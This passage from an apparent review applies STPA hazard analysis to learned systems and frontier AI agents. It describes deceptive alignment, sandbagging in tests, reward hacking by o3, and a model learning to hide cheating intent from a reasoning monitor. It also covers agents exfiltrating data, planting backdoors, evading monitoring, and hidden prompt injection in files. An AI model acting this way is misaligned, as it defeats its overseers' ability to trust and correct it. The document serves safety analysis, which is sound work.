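*Outer misalignment* occurs when training rewards something other than what the developers want. The controller believes that training optimized the system for X, but it rewarded a slightly different X′, and the tests did not reveal the difference. For a storage agent, X might be well-organized storage and X′ the amount of free space.

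*Inner misalignment* occurs when the trained system pursues a different goal from the one the controller believes it pursues. Barrett and colleagues attribute this goal to a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. A storage agent that earned its rewards by deleting old files might come to treat deleting them as a goal in itself. Evaluation before deployment does not reveal this, because the system behaves correctly on the test cases.

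In *deceptive alignment*, the system strategically behaves as people intend when it recognizes that they are evaluating it, and pursues its real goal when it is less likely to be caught. The controller takes the test results as proof of alignment.

Barrett and colleagues also include controllers with other false beliefs. A controller may underestimate what the system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately performed badly in tests. A controller may also overestimate the system's abilities, or not notice that conditions have changed since training.

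Their main product is a table that analysts can use as a list of prompts. Each row links a characteristic of AI to a loss scenario and the kind of control problem that results. These four rows are condensed from the table.

| Characteristic | Loss scenario | Control problem | Cause in STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value of AI creates dependency | People deploy the system with inadequate safety constraints | Command not provided | Inadequate control algorithm |
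| Uncertainty about AI capabilities | The controller applies a rule in the wrong place | Command provided at the wrong time | Inadequate control algorithm |
| Deception | The system gives inaccurate information to the sensors | Command executed improperly | Flawed process model |
| Outer misalignment, agency and situational awareness | The system has different goals and obeys only when obedience does not interfere with them | Shutdown not provided, or operation continued for the wrong duration | Flawed process model |

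The row on different goals shows how hard it is to assign misalignment to one part of the control loop. The table attributes the problem to the human controller's process model, but in the accompanying discussion, Barrett and colleagues describe almost the same scenario as a problem in the controlled process, because the system does not carry out commands. Both descriptions are valid, but the first will lead a team to improve its evaluations and the second to look for a way to enforce its commands.

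Treating disobedience as one kind of failure also groups very different systems together. In one scenario, the system refuses a command because obeying would cause a hazard the controller has not foreseen, and in another it refuses because it has goals of its own. To the controller, both look like an unresponsive process. Forcing the command through would make the first situation more dangerous and the second safer.

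Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of its work. In one scenario, training has taught the agent to value privacy so highly that it does not flag messages when doing so would identify someone. In another, the agent knows how the overseers choose their samples and follows instructions only for messages it expects them to check. The privacy scenario has two labels, inadequate operation of the process and a flawed process model in the controller, and together they are more informative than either alone. Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, which is a modest result because they designed both the framework and the case.

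By convention, a UCA states the true situation, but one UCA in the case states a belief instead: the human controller "believes the AI agent is safe" and returns it to service. An analyst who starts from that wording may overlook another cause that Barrett and colleagues list, in which the controller knows about the danger but depends on the agent too heavily to keep it switched off.

The paper states that its framework does not address alignment or help anyone decide whether to train or deploy more capable systems. The framework is meant to organize reasoning about control, assuming such systems exist. For misalignment, this means an analyst can use the table to find out how an unintended goal might defeat human control, but not how to give the system a different goal.

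### One deletion, three causes

The difference between a wrong belief and a wrong goal is easiest to see when both lead to the same unsafe control action (UCA). For example, "the agent deletes a dataset when a research team needs it and no other copy exists" is the same UCA whatever the agent's reason.

| Why the agent deleted the dataset | Heading in STPA | Specific remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The catalog wrongly listed the dataset as abandoned | Inadequate process model, from incorrect feedback | Correct the catalog and have the agent check recent use before it deletes anything |
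| Training rewarded free disk space, and the agent deleted the dataset knowing that the team needed it | No heading of its own; closest to an inadequate control algorithm or to Thomas's "responsibilities" | Change the reward and retrain the agent |
| An engineer told the agent to delete it | Unsafe input from another controller | Find out why the engineer gave the instruction, and require a second approval |

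Some protections work in all three cases. If the storage system keeps every deleted file for 30 days, the team can recover its data whether the agent was mistaken, misaligned or obedient.

The cause still helps predict what the agent will do next. An agent that believed a faulty catalog entry is likely to behave well wherever the catalog is correct. An agent that pursues free disk space may respond to a ban on deletion by shortening log files, reducing the quality of stored images or moving data onto another team's server. Each is a different command with its own UCAs. A wrong goal can therefore lead to UCAs throughout the list of control actions, and blocking one command at a time leaves the agent with a reason to use the others.

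A fourth explanation is that no UCA occurred. The agent might have sent a command to archive the dataset, and the storage service deleted it instead. The loss would be the same, but the agent would have acted correctly, and the storage service would need fixing.

Instructions that reach an agent through its own tools are harder to classify. An attacker who hides "delete this dataset" in a file that the agent reads has no authority over the agent and is not one of its controllers. The file is feedback that the agent has misinterpreted as a command. STPA would then place the cause in the process model. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask of each scenario how an adversary could have inserted or altered the information.

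### Would accurate feedback have prevented it?

To help separate a wrong belief from the other causes, the analyst can ask whether the agent would still have deleted the dataset if it had received accurate feedback about the dataset's status. Developers can test this by recreating the situation in an isolated copy of the system and running it many times with the faulty catalog and many times with a corrected one. The repetition is necessary because a language model may act differently on identical input. If the agent deletes the dataset in eight of ten runs with the faulty catalog and in none with the corrected one, a false belief is the likely explanation. If it deletes the dataset equally often with both, better feedback will not solve the problem.

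An agent that keeps deleting data does not necessarily have a wrong goal. It may be following an engineer's instruction or a crude rule, such as deleting everything older than 90 days. Developers can test for the instruction by removing it and checking whether the deletions stop. Distinguishing a crude rule from a wrong goal is harder, but they can block deletion and watch whether the agent looks for another way to free disk space.

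An agent with a wrong goal can also pass the test. Accurate feedback might show that the system automatically restores any dataset in use, so deleting one would free no space. The agent would then leave the dataset alone but keep its wrong goal. A deceptively aligned agent might behave well because it recognizes the recreated situation as a test.

The test may also fail to identify cases where the agent receives correct feedback but ignores it. STPA counts this as a process model flaw, but supplying the same information again may change nothing. The agent could be overlooking the information by accident or disregarding it because it is irrelevant to the agent's goal.

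The hardest cases concern beliefs about what people want. An agent may intend to do what its user wants but wrongly believe that the user cares only about freeing disk space. It would delete the dataset even with accurate feedback about the data, but not with accurate feedback about the user's wishes. An analyst therefore needs to know whether an agent understood what the user wanted before concluding that it has a wrong goal.

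### Whether models recognize their own exploits

Researchers have studied this question through *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at two sets of tasks. It found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at HCAST, a broader set that consists largely of software tasks. METR attributed the gap mainly to the model being able to see the full scoring code in RE-Bench.

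In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that answer as its own. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

These answers count against the explanation that o3 misunderstood what users want, but they are weaker evidence about what guided its actions. A model can recognize cheating when asked about it without having considered it while working. Ten answers to a direct question are also a small sample, and the question may have suggested that something was wrong.

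A model's written reasoning is more direct evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a model during training on programming tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and in some cases its reasoning included an explicit plan to get past the tests without solving the problem. A second model that monitored it caught 95 percent of the main exploits when it could read this reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The plan to exploit the tests was therefore often present before the act.

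In such cases, the model had the relevant information about the user's wishes and acted against it, so an analyst using STPA would not classify the cause as a false belief about those wishes. A clearer description of the task is unlikely to be enough. The analyst is more likely to find the cause in the scoring rule and the training that rewarded the exploit. However, written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reaches its decisions, so an exploit that the model never mentions could still result from a misunderstanding.

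Baker and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept exploiting the tests. The penalty had removed the monitor's best source of feedback, so an overseer who looked only at the reasoning would have formed a false belief about what the model was doing.

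## How STPA studies modeled machine learning components

A model that exploits its scoring rule learned to do so from a rule that people wrote and training that they ran. STPA can treat those people as controllers too, and choosing a bad scoring rule can be one of their UCAs. Most early STPA studies of machine learning could not include this UCA because they started with an already trained system.

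Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed this early work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They searched titles and abstracts, which gave them 144 papers, and kept 31 that dealt substantively with both STPA and learning systems. They compared these 31 papers, published from 2015 to 2023, from five perspectives.

| Perspective | What the 31 papers did |
|---|---|
| Property of concern | All consider safety; five add security, two privacy and one reliability |
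| System studied | Eleven study road vehicles; others study ships, drones, robots, cranes and a smart television |
| Changes to STPA | Seventeen modify STPA or combine it with another method |
| Results | All derive safety requirements; four add test cases and four propose new system designs |
| Process modeled | Twenty-nine model only the system in operation; two also model its development |

The last row shows one of two gaps that the survey reports. Engineers can usually find the root causes of failures in conventional equipment by studying how it operates, but a learned component may fail because of its data, architecture or training, and operating records may not show any of these causes. The other gap is that every study stopped at the level of whole components, so a neural network appeared as a single box.

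### Extending the analysis back into training

Qi and colleagues proposed the DeepSTPA method to close both gaps. They demonstrated it on automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. Their example used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. The learned part was a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. The system normally sends the action with the highest estimate to the brakes.

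Other researchers had earlier applied STPA to emergency braking, covering the control loop of sensors, controller and actuators. DeepSTPA keeps that loop and adds the stages before it.

1. **Environment preparation.** Developers write the reward function and build the simulated driving scenarios.
2. **Training.** They choose the network's architecture, how often it should try unfamiliar actions, and how it stores past experience for reuse.
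3. **Evaluation.** They test the trained network in simulation or on real roads.
4. **Deployment.** They install the network in the car, where ordinary STPA begins.

Each stage's output is used in the next, so an analyst can trace a hazard found on the road back to a decision made in the simulator. DeepSTPA also divides the deployed network into its layers, which take the place of the control algorithm and process model. Qi and colleagues give five example UCAs.

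| Label | Unsafe control action | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Incomplete reward function design | Environment preparation |
| UCA-2 | Wrong setting for the training process | Training |
| UCA-3 | The braking component does not provide the correct signal | The car in operation |
| UCA-4 | A layer scans its input too coarsely and extracts too little information | Inside the network |
| UCA-5 | The network's highest estimate of future reward differs from the true maximum | Inside the network |

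Ordinary STPA would find only UCA-3. UCA-4 and UCA-5 are better described as causes of UCA-3, since neither is a command that a controller gives in some context. The first two entries describe decisions by a controller, but they leave out the context and the hazard that Leveson and Thomas require. Some of the remedies are also generic. For UCA-5, Qi and colleagues recommend letting the network learn from stored experience, but their system diagram already includes a store for it.

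DeepSTPA's developers rate their method as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially", but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult to apply. They acknowledge that the fuller coverage is not surprising, because DeepSTPA's larger diagram contains more commands to examine. The comparison does not establish that identifying the extra hazards and causes would have prevented accidents.

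UCA-1 is the most useful addition for studying misalignment because it lets analysts treat an unintended goal as a mistake by the developers. Qi and colleagues describe the consequence as poor performance and incorrect signals. They do not consider a system that performs very well at the wrong task, which an incomplete reward function can produce.

### A monitor that overrides the network

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several partners analyzed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*). The network is trained with reinforcement learning. Its commands pass through *run-time assurance*, a separate monitor that changes any command that would cause a collision or take the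 aircraft outside its permitted airspace.

The monitor makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. If the network wants command u_des and the aircraft is in state x, the monitor picks the command u that solves

minimize ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i.

Each function BC_i depends on a safety margin h_i(x), which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. The constraint is

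BC_i(x, u) = (rate of change of h_i under command u) + α(h_i) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When the margin is large, the aircraft may reduce it quickly. As the margin shrinks, the permitted rate falls, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. Distance alone is not an adequate margin, because a wingman at the minimum distance may be closing too fast to avoid a crash. The margin must therefore also reflect speed and how sharply the aircraft can maneuver.

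In addition to the monitor, a separate *envelope protection monitor* switches off the experimental controls if values such as speed or roll exceed set limits, and a human safety pilot can take over at any time. The network is near the bottom of the control structure, below the pilot and test engineer. It receives reports of both aircraft's positions and proposes pitch, roll, speed and yaw. The analysis replaces the control algorithm and process model with a learned *policy*, which maps the aircraft's state to a command.

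Hobbs and colleagues examined the signals in this structure, and their results for the network are short.

| UCA of the network | Cause given | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Provides a command that would cause a collision, loss of control or another listed hazard | Training that does not consider safety constraints | Train with penalties for violating constraints, or with the monitor active, or both |
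| Does not provide a command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Does not provide data for recording | A design flaw or too little time | Check that there is enough time to record, and alert the crew if recording fails |
| Provides a command too early or too late | The network is out of step with the monitor and the airframe | Synchronize all of them to the same clock |

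Hobbs and colleagues list nine possible causes of the monitor's unsafe command, including bad position reports, mismatched units and a wrongly entered airspace boundary, but only one cause, training, for the network's corresponding command. An engineer can break the monitor down into inputs, calculations and outputs and ask how each could go wrong, but can't break down a learned policy this way. Yet nobody who trains the network appears in the control structure, which consists of the ground station, the two aircraft with their crews, and other air traffic.

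An unintended goal could therefore appear only as training that ignored the safety constraints. But the design does not rely on knowing the network's goal, because a working monitor whose constraints describe the danger correctly will prevent a collision whether the network has misjudged a distance or learned to fly at the lead aircraft.

The monitor does not protect against harms outside the constraints it enforces. Hobbs and colleagues also list four "soft" constraints that it does not enforce, which the network should normally satisfy but may break briefly. For example, the wingman should stay out of the turbulent jet wash behind the lead aircraft, because lingering there can cause wear or loss of control, though passing through quickly may be harmless. Training has to teach the network these soft constraints, and the safety pilot has to watch for violations.

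For a coding agent, a comparable monitor could block deletion of any directory that has no backup, which is easy to check. A rule against deleting anything a colleague still needs is much harder to enforce, because no sensor measures how close the agent is to breaking it.

### Systems that change their own controllers

A monitor with fixed constraints relies on engineers knowing in advance which behavior is safe. They may not know this for self-adaptive systems, which change their own settings or structure while running. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extended STPA to such systems. A self-adaptive system has a *managed system*, which does the work, and a *managing system*, which adjusts it. Earlier analysts had mostly looked for faults in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would adjust it correctly.

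Diemert and Weber place the managing system above the managed system and divide it into four controllers. A monitor collects information, an analyzer generates options, a planner chooses among them, and an executor applies the choice. All four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their process model and contains models of the managed system, the environment, and the goals the system should satisfy.

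The analysis then depends on how freely the system can adapt.

| Type of adaptation | What the managing system may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that do not affect safety-critical functions |
| I | Choose from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions |
| II | Choose from a fixed set of options, after checking that the conditions for using the chosen one safely are met |
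| III | Use options that engineers could not define or show to be safe in advance, after assessing them while running |

For Type III, Diemert and Weber tell analysts to consider whether the stored goals are out of date or conflict. In one of their examples, a network of wireless sensors reports incidents to security staff. When interference weakens the signal, the planner needs to choose a new configuration. Its goals conflict, so no configuration satisfies them all, and it produces no plan. Some sensors can no longer transmit, and an incident goes unreported.

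This approach lets analysts represent a wrong goal explicitly in the control structure, which standard STPA does not. Diemert and Weber also allow for a higher controller that changes the goals, so an analyst can ask who set them and whether they were updated in time. The approach works because the goals are recorded in a form that engineers can inspect. Self-adaptive systems need not use machine learning, however, and training does not produce such a record. If analysts fill in the goal model for a learned controller from its design documents, they will record the goal its developers intended, which may not be the goal the system pursues.

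The classification is still useful for AI agents. An agent that can only choose among approved operations resembles Type I or II, while one that writes and runs its own programs is closer to Type III. Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems, including a water heater with one hazard and eight UCAs and an underwater vehicle with three hazards and 45 UCAs. The trials show that analysts can carry out the method, but Diemert and Weber did not compare it with ordinary STPA or test whether different analysts get the same results.

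### Including the people around the model

Many machine learning products have less clear boundaries than the wingman and the water heater, because separate teams collect the data, train the model and put it to use. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, since revised) applied STPA to three such products. One uses linear regression to warn doctors about sepsis in premature infants, another uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses, and the third generates images from text for artists planning videos. The researchers turned the lessons into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

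Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams for each product, covering stages of development and use. They did not center the analysis on the model because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. In the diagrams for data collection, teams of people are controllers and the dataset is a controlled process. During use, the insulin agent is a controller because it sets doses without a person in the loop.

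The sepsis model's role in the control structure depends on how the hospital uses it. The model supplies information if doctors are free to ignore its warnings, but it effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow the warnings, because it then constrains their decisions. This shift requires no change to the model's code. An AI agent's authority can likewise grow through workplace habits and policies as well as through technical permissions.

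For the insulin agent, Rismani and colleagues suggest a map of the environment as the process model and a reward model as the control algorithm. The second choice is questionable because the learned policy selects each dose. The reward only guides the training of that policy, even if the agent keeps learning during use. An analyst who treats the reward as the control algorithm will assume that the agent pursues what its designers rewarded, but a study of misalignment needs to examine that assumption.

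The UCAs in the three cases fell into three broad groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication between teams. For example, a pump might release too little insulin, developers might set an image filter too loosely, or a team might receive incomplete safety requirements. An unintended goal could result from a poor design decision. It could also emerge later, and PHASE tells analysts to look for changes in a system's capabilities after retraining, updates or wider use.

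Rismani and colleagues expect their diagrams to help with AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, by showing where people do and do not have control. They did not study such an agent, so their cases support this only indirectly, although the insulin agent does act without human approval.

### The network as a black box

Later work has often treated the learned component as something analysts cannot usefully break down into parts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) calls the model an inherently "unreliable" module and concentrates on the software and people around it. Its example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The chatbot has few safeguards and may ignore its instructions, make up information or get facts wrong.

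Hong and colleagues used a language model to generate suggestions and listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. PHASE, by contrast, advises analysts to list at most ten losses. The long list included risks that Hong and colleagues say they would otherwise have missed, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. It also included entries that describe a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard".

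In Hong and colleagues' control structure, data scientists are above the language model and can change its version or instructions. One UCA they identified for this command is upgrading the model before checking the effects, possibly because the data scientists trust the new version too much. Another is making a needed change too late, possibly because they have too much data to review. The study specifies no control algorithm or process model for the language model, so it has no place to record a goal the model might have. If the chatbot favored trails that kept users talking to it, an analyst using this method would record the bad recommendations as errors.

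*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), the newest successor outside the work on frontier agents, examines the learned component by experiment. It argues that a neural network trained end to end has no separate functions for an analyst to draw, so it replaces the control structure with a sequence of subtasks. In its example, a small drone delivers a package in a forest, and the subtasks are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The drone must stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles and deliver the package within 0.5 meters of its target.

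RL-STPA then works through a cycle.

1. Engineers train one policy for the whole mission. For the drone, this took 20 million simulated time steps.
2. They test the policy separately on each subtask.
3. They look for UCAs, such as an action that is too strong, too late, missing or wrong for the situation.
4. They repeat the tests under disturbances, including sensor noise, slow motors, fog and winds of up to 40 miles per hour, to find out when and why the UCAs occur.
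5. They change the reward function or the training scenarios, retrain the policy and test again.

If the drone lands badly in wind, for example, engineers might train it in more varied wind and penalize hard landings. They can also restrict the conditions in which it is allowed to fly. Senczyszyn and colleagues state that the method cannot give formal guarantees for an arbitrary neural network, and that people still have to interpret the results.

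This procedure has an important advantage over the studies that analyzed designs on paper, because it tests what the drone learned. Whether it would expose an unintended goal depends on which disturbances are tested. Suppose the target was next to the tallest tree in every training scenario, and the drone learned to fly to tall trees. More wind or sensor noise would show how reliably it reaches the tree, but only moving the target away from the tree would show that it had learned the wrong destination.

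Engineers act as controllers of the training process when they change the reward in step 5. Because RL-STPA drops the control structure, it does not list the UCAs they might commit in doing so.

### Three strategies and their blind spots

These studies handled learned components in three main ways. The approaches are compatible, and each gives engineers different information about a system with an unintended goal.

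| Strategy | Example | What it offers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the network as a black box that makes errors | Hong and colleagues; Senczyszyn and colleagues | Safeguards around the model, and evidence of when it behaves unsafely | A wrong goal that looks like scattered errors or does not affect the tests |
| Bound the network with a conventional controller | Hobbs and colleagues | Protection from specified hazards, whatever the network's goal | Harm that nobody has written as a constraint |
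| Treat training as a control loop | Qi and colleagues | A link from unsafe behavior to a decision by the developers | Flaws in training that nobody has noticed |

Bounding is the strongest protection where engineers can state the constraint precisely and the monitor receives reliable information. But it does not explain why the network keeps generating unsafe commands, so developers need to analyze the training to learn how to produce a better network.

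### How a reward function becomes a UCA

An invented reward function for emergency braking shows how this analysis works. Whenever the car's sensors report an object ahead, the system either brakes or continues. During training it receives

- −C points if it continues and hits something,
- −b points if it brakes, and
- 0 points if it continues and the road is clear.

Let p be the probability that the object is real and in the car's path. To keep the calculation simple, assume that braking always prevents the collision. Braking then costs b points, and continuing costs pC points on average. A system that has learned to maximize its reward will brake whenever pC > b, which means whenever

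p > b/C.

Suppose the developers set C = 100 but forget to include a penalty for braking, so b = 0. The system will brake if there is any chance that the object is real, even when it is almost certainly a shadow. In heavy traffic, the car behind may hit the braking car. If the developers set b = 1, the system brakes when the probability is above 1 percent. With b = 20, it brakes only above 20 percent, so it would continue toward a shape that has a 15 percent chance of being a pedestrian.

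The developers wanted a car that avoids accidents. With b = 0, they trained one that avoids hitting anything in front of it, regardless of the danger to traffic behind. An analyst using ordinary STPA would record the UCA as "the braking system provides Brake when the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind". If the analyst then searched the car for causes, they might find that the sensors work and the estimate of p is accurate. The system brakes because its training rewarded that action most.

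Treating training as a control loop lets the analyst go one step further back. The developers are the controller, and the reward function is one of their control actions. The training run and the network that it produces are the controlled process. Test results are the feedback, and the developers' process model includes the belief that the reward expresses what they want. With the five parts that Leveson and Thomas require, Qi and colleagues' "incomplete reward function design" becomes a complete UCA:

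- **Source:** the developers
- **Type:** provide
- **Control action:** the reward function
- **Context:** when it has no cost for unnecessary braking and the system will drive in traffic
- **Hazard:** the car slows sharply with another vehicle close behind

Reversing this UCA gives the constraint that developers must penalize unnecessary braking in any reward function they use to train a braking system for traffic.

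The developers can also commit UCAs of the other three types.

| UCA type | Example for the developers |
|---|---|
| Not provided | They do not provide a corrected reward function when tests show braking on clear roads |
| Wrong timing or order | They provide the correction after the trained system is already in customers' cars |
| Wrong duration | They stop training before the system has practiced with vehicles behind it |

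Even with a correct reward function, a system may not learn the intended goal. For example, if every stopped vehicle in the developers' simulator has its brake lights on, the system might learn to brake for red lights and then fail to stop for a broken-down truck whose lights are off. The UCA in that case is that the developers provide training scenarios in which stopped vehicles always have their brake lights on, when the system will meet stopped vehicles with their lights off.

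Both UCAs are easy to write once someone knows about the flaw, but they are harder to predict. Any feature that happened to accompany success in training could become part of what the system learned to pursue, and a simulator may contain thousands of such features. Tests like those in RL-STPA can help if they separate the features rather than only add noise. Turning off the brake lights in the simulator would reveal the problem with the truck, and developers could then use the training loop to find which decision they need to change.

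## How STPA studies modeled frontier AI agents

Two studies have applied all four steps of STPA to a frontier AI agent, which runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike an emergency braking system, whose developers know it will do one job in traffic, such an agent can do many kinds of work, often inside the company that built it. Both studies left out training and modeled an agent already at work in an AI company. They examined what harm could follow from the agent's commands and from those of the people around it.

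### A research agent of unknown trustworthiness

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical agent that runs experiments for an AI company's researchers. The agent reads and writes files in a code repository and uses a web browser. Some of the code contains algorithmic ideas the company wants to keep secret, and nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and looked for causes of harm the sketch did not make explicit.

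The system under analysis is the whole company during the agent's deployment. Mylius lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and operational capacity. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. The demonstration covers only the loss of intellectual property.

There are 18 hazards, of which the paper prints four:

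- **H1:** The agent transmits sensitive data to external entities.
- **H2:** The agent creates unauthorized communication channels.
- **H3:** The agent embeds sensitive data in outputs that seem harmless.
- **H4:** The agent installs or creates backdoors in code or systems.

All four hazards are actions by the agent, whereas Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system. Reworded as a state, H1 would be "sensitive data is outside the company's control", which would also cover an employee who uploads a file to the wrong place. Mylius's wording identifies the agent as the cause of the harm before the search for causes begins. This is understandable, because the hazards come from a threat model about theft by the agent, but it makes the analysis narrower than STPA normally is.

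The UCA table has a row for each control action and a column for each of the four types. The printed part covers four control actions, including the shutdown of the whole deployment, and the numbering runs to at least 24. Some entries also list the hazards they lead to, so that a reader can trace them back to a loss. One row deals with the agent's requests for data from the company's file storage. Three of its entries are:

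| UCA type | Entry for the agent's data requests |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not request data it needs, which hurts productivity |
| Wrong timing or order | The software that reviews requests responds too slowly, which delays access |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps its access to data for longer than the task requires |

The duration entry is useful because an agent that keeps access it no longer needs has more opportunity to leak something. The timing entry is in the wrong row because a slow response is an action of the review software, and the agent's request may have been on time. Filling in the columns helps an analyst think of more cases, but it does not ensure that each entry belongs to the controller in question.

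Mylius discusses five objections to using STPA in AI companies: the process is too heavy, it costs too much, the companies lack the expertise, it is subjective, and existing methods may be good enough. On cost, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. On subjectivity, Mylius replies that expert judgment may be the best guide available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe.

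Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The original safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding more causes than it contained is weak evidence of how STPA compares with those methods. Mylius recommends that companies run a small pilot, record how much staff time it takes and compare the results with those of their current methods. A trial on a real system, with information from its developers, would be especially valuable.

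### A coding agent at a generic developer

For the next study, published in June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues also lacked that information. They invented a generic AI developer based on public documents, including safety frameworks and risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind's safety framework, and laws in California and the European Union. This developer protects its model weights, monitors its agents, normally has a person review code before it enters the shared codebase, and restricts what at least some agents can run. The researchers asked whether people could still lose control, meaning they could no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

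Four of their six losses closely match Mylius's: intellectual property, reputation, revenue and legal standing. The other two are the integrity of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, and human control over its infrastructure or codebase. Listing control separately matters for misalignment because a company can gradually lose control of its codebase before anyone has stolen or broken anything.

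Their eight hazards are conditions of the company, and none names a harmful act by the agent.

| Hazard | Condition |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | The company integrates AI output without effective independent checks |
| H-3 | Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
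| H-5 | The agent's task goes beyond the work for which the company has validated it |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than overseers can detect problems and intervene |
| H-7 | The AI system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data |
| H-8 | Technical or operational dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown |

This wording follows the handbook more closely than Mylius's does, and an analyst can use it without knowing the agent's goals. But the list of hazards omits the state that writing a backdoor most directly creates, which is a codebase with a backdoor in it. Carlucci and colleagues link the UCA of writing harmful code, such as a backdoor, to five of the listed hazards, including excess permissions, even though writing a backdoor does not give the agent excess permissions.

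The three controllers in their diagram have seven control actions between them, for which Carlucci and colleagues found 22 UCAs.

| Controller | Control actions | Number of UCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Shut down the agent, give it instructions by chat, change its permissions | 11 |
| Oversight team | Shut down the agent, replace its output with that of a more trusted model | 5 |
| AI agent | Write code, run shell commands | 6 |

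The agent gives two kinds of command and receives five. If it runs commands beyond its task, using permissions the engineer should have withdrawn, the table has one unsafe control action (UCA) for the agent and another for the engineer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats only people as controllers, so it could record the engineer's UCA but not the agent's.

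The engineer has two roles as well, but the table contains no command from the oversight team to the engineer, so it omits rules about which tasks engineers may hand to an agent. The duration column is empty in all seven rows. Mylius classified access kept too long as a wrong duration, but Carlucci and colleagues classified the nearest case, permissions that nobody reduced, as a command not provided.

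For step four, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios using Thomas's four classes. A separate instance of the model then grouped these into more general scenarios, and the published table contains 35. The researchers warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios an analyst considers, and they present the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

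### What two companion methods added

Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same developer. Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback in a written description of how an organization is meant to work. They use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to model everyday work as linked activities and examine how normal variation in several of them could combine to cause harm.

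| Method | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| STPA | An engineer reduces the agent's permissions, but the agent can still use a stored credential issued before the change |
| STECA | Public documents describe the software that enforces access rules, but not who writes the rules |
| FRAM | Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later code |

STPA was the only one of the three to examine individual commands, so it identified specific ways a permission change or an instruction could go wrong. STECA found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published material. Four important tasks had no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risk and reporting incidents, both of which California law requires. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that someone inside each company may well do these tasks, but an outsider cannot tell.

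FRAM showed how oversight could weaken even when everyone does their work acceptably. For example, after a model upgrade, monitoring may still be set up for the old model. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first and then look for confirmation in the code. These cases are easy to miss in a table of UCAs because no single command has to be obviously wrong.

Some of these differences come from the diagrams rather than the methods. The STECA model has fifteen controllers, while the STPA model has three. If the STPA diagram had a separate box for whoever writes the access rules, an analyst would have asked what happens if that person does not update them. The findings also partly overlap, since the loop in which the agent's code becomes its own standard is an instance of H-7, a hazard already on the STPA list. Carlucci and colleagues ran all three methods in parallel,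 but suggest that future analysts use STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM.

FRAM has a more basic limit for misaligned agents. It assumes that variation arises because people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately changes its behavior to avoid monitoring violates that assumption, and Carlucci and colleagues place such agents outside the method's normal scope.

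### What the studies assumed about the agent's goal

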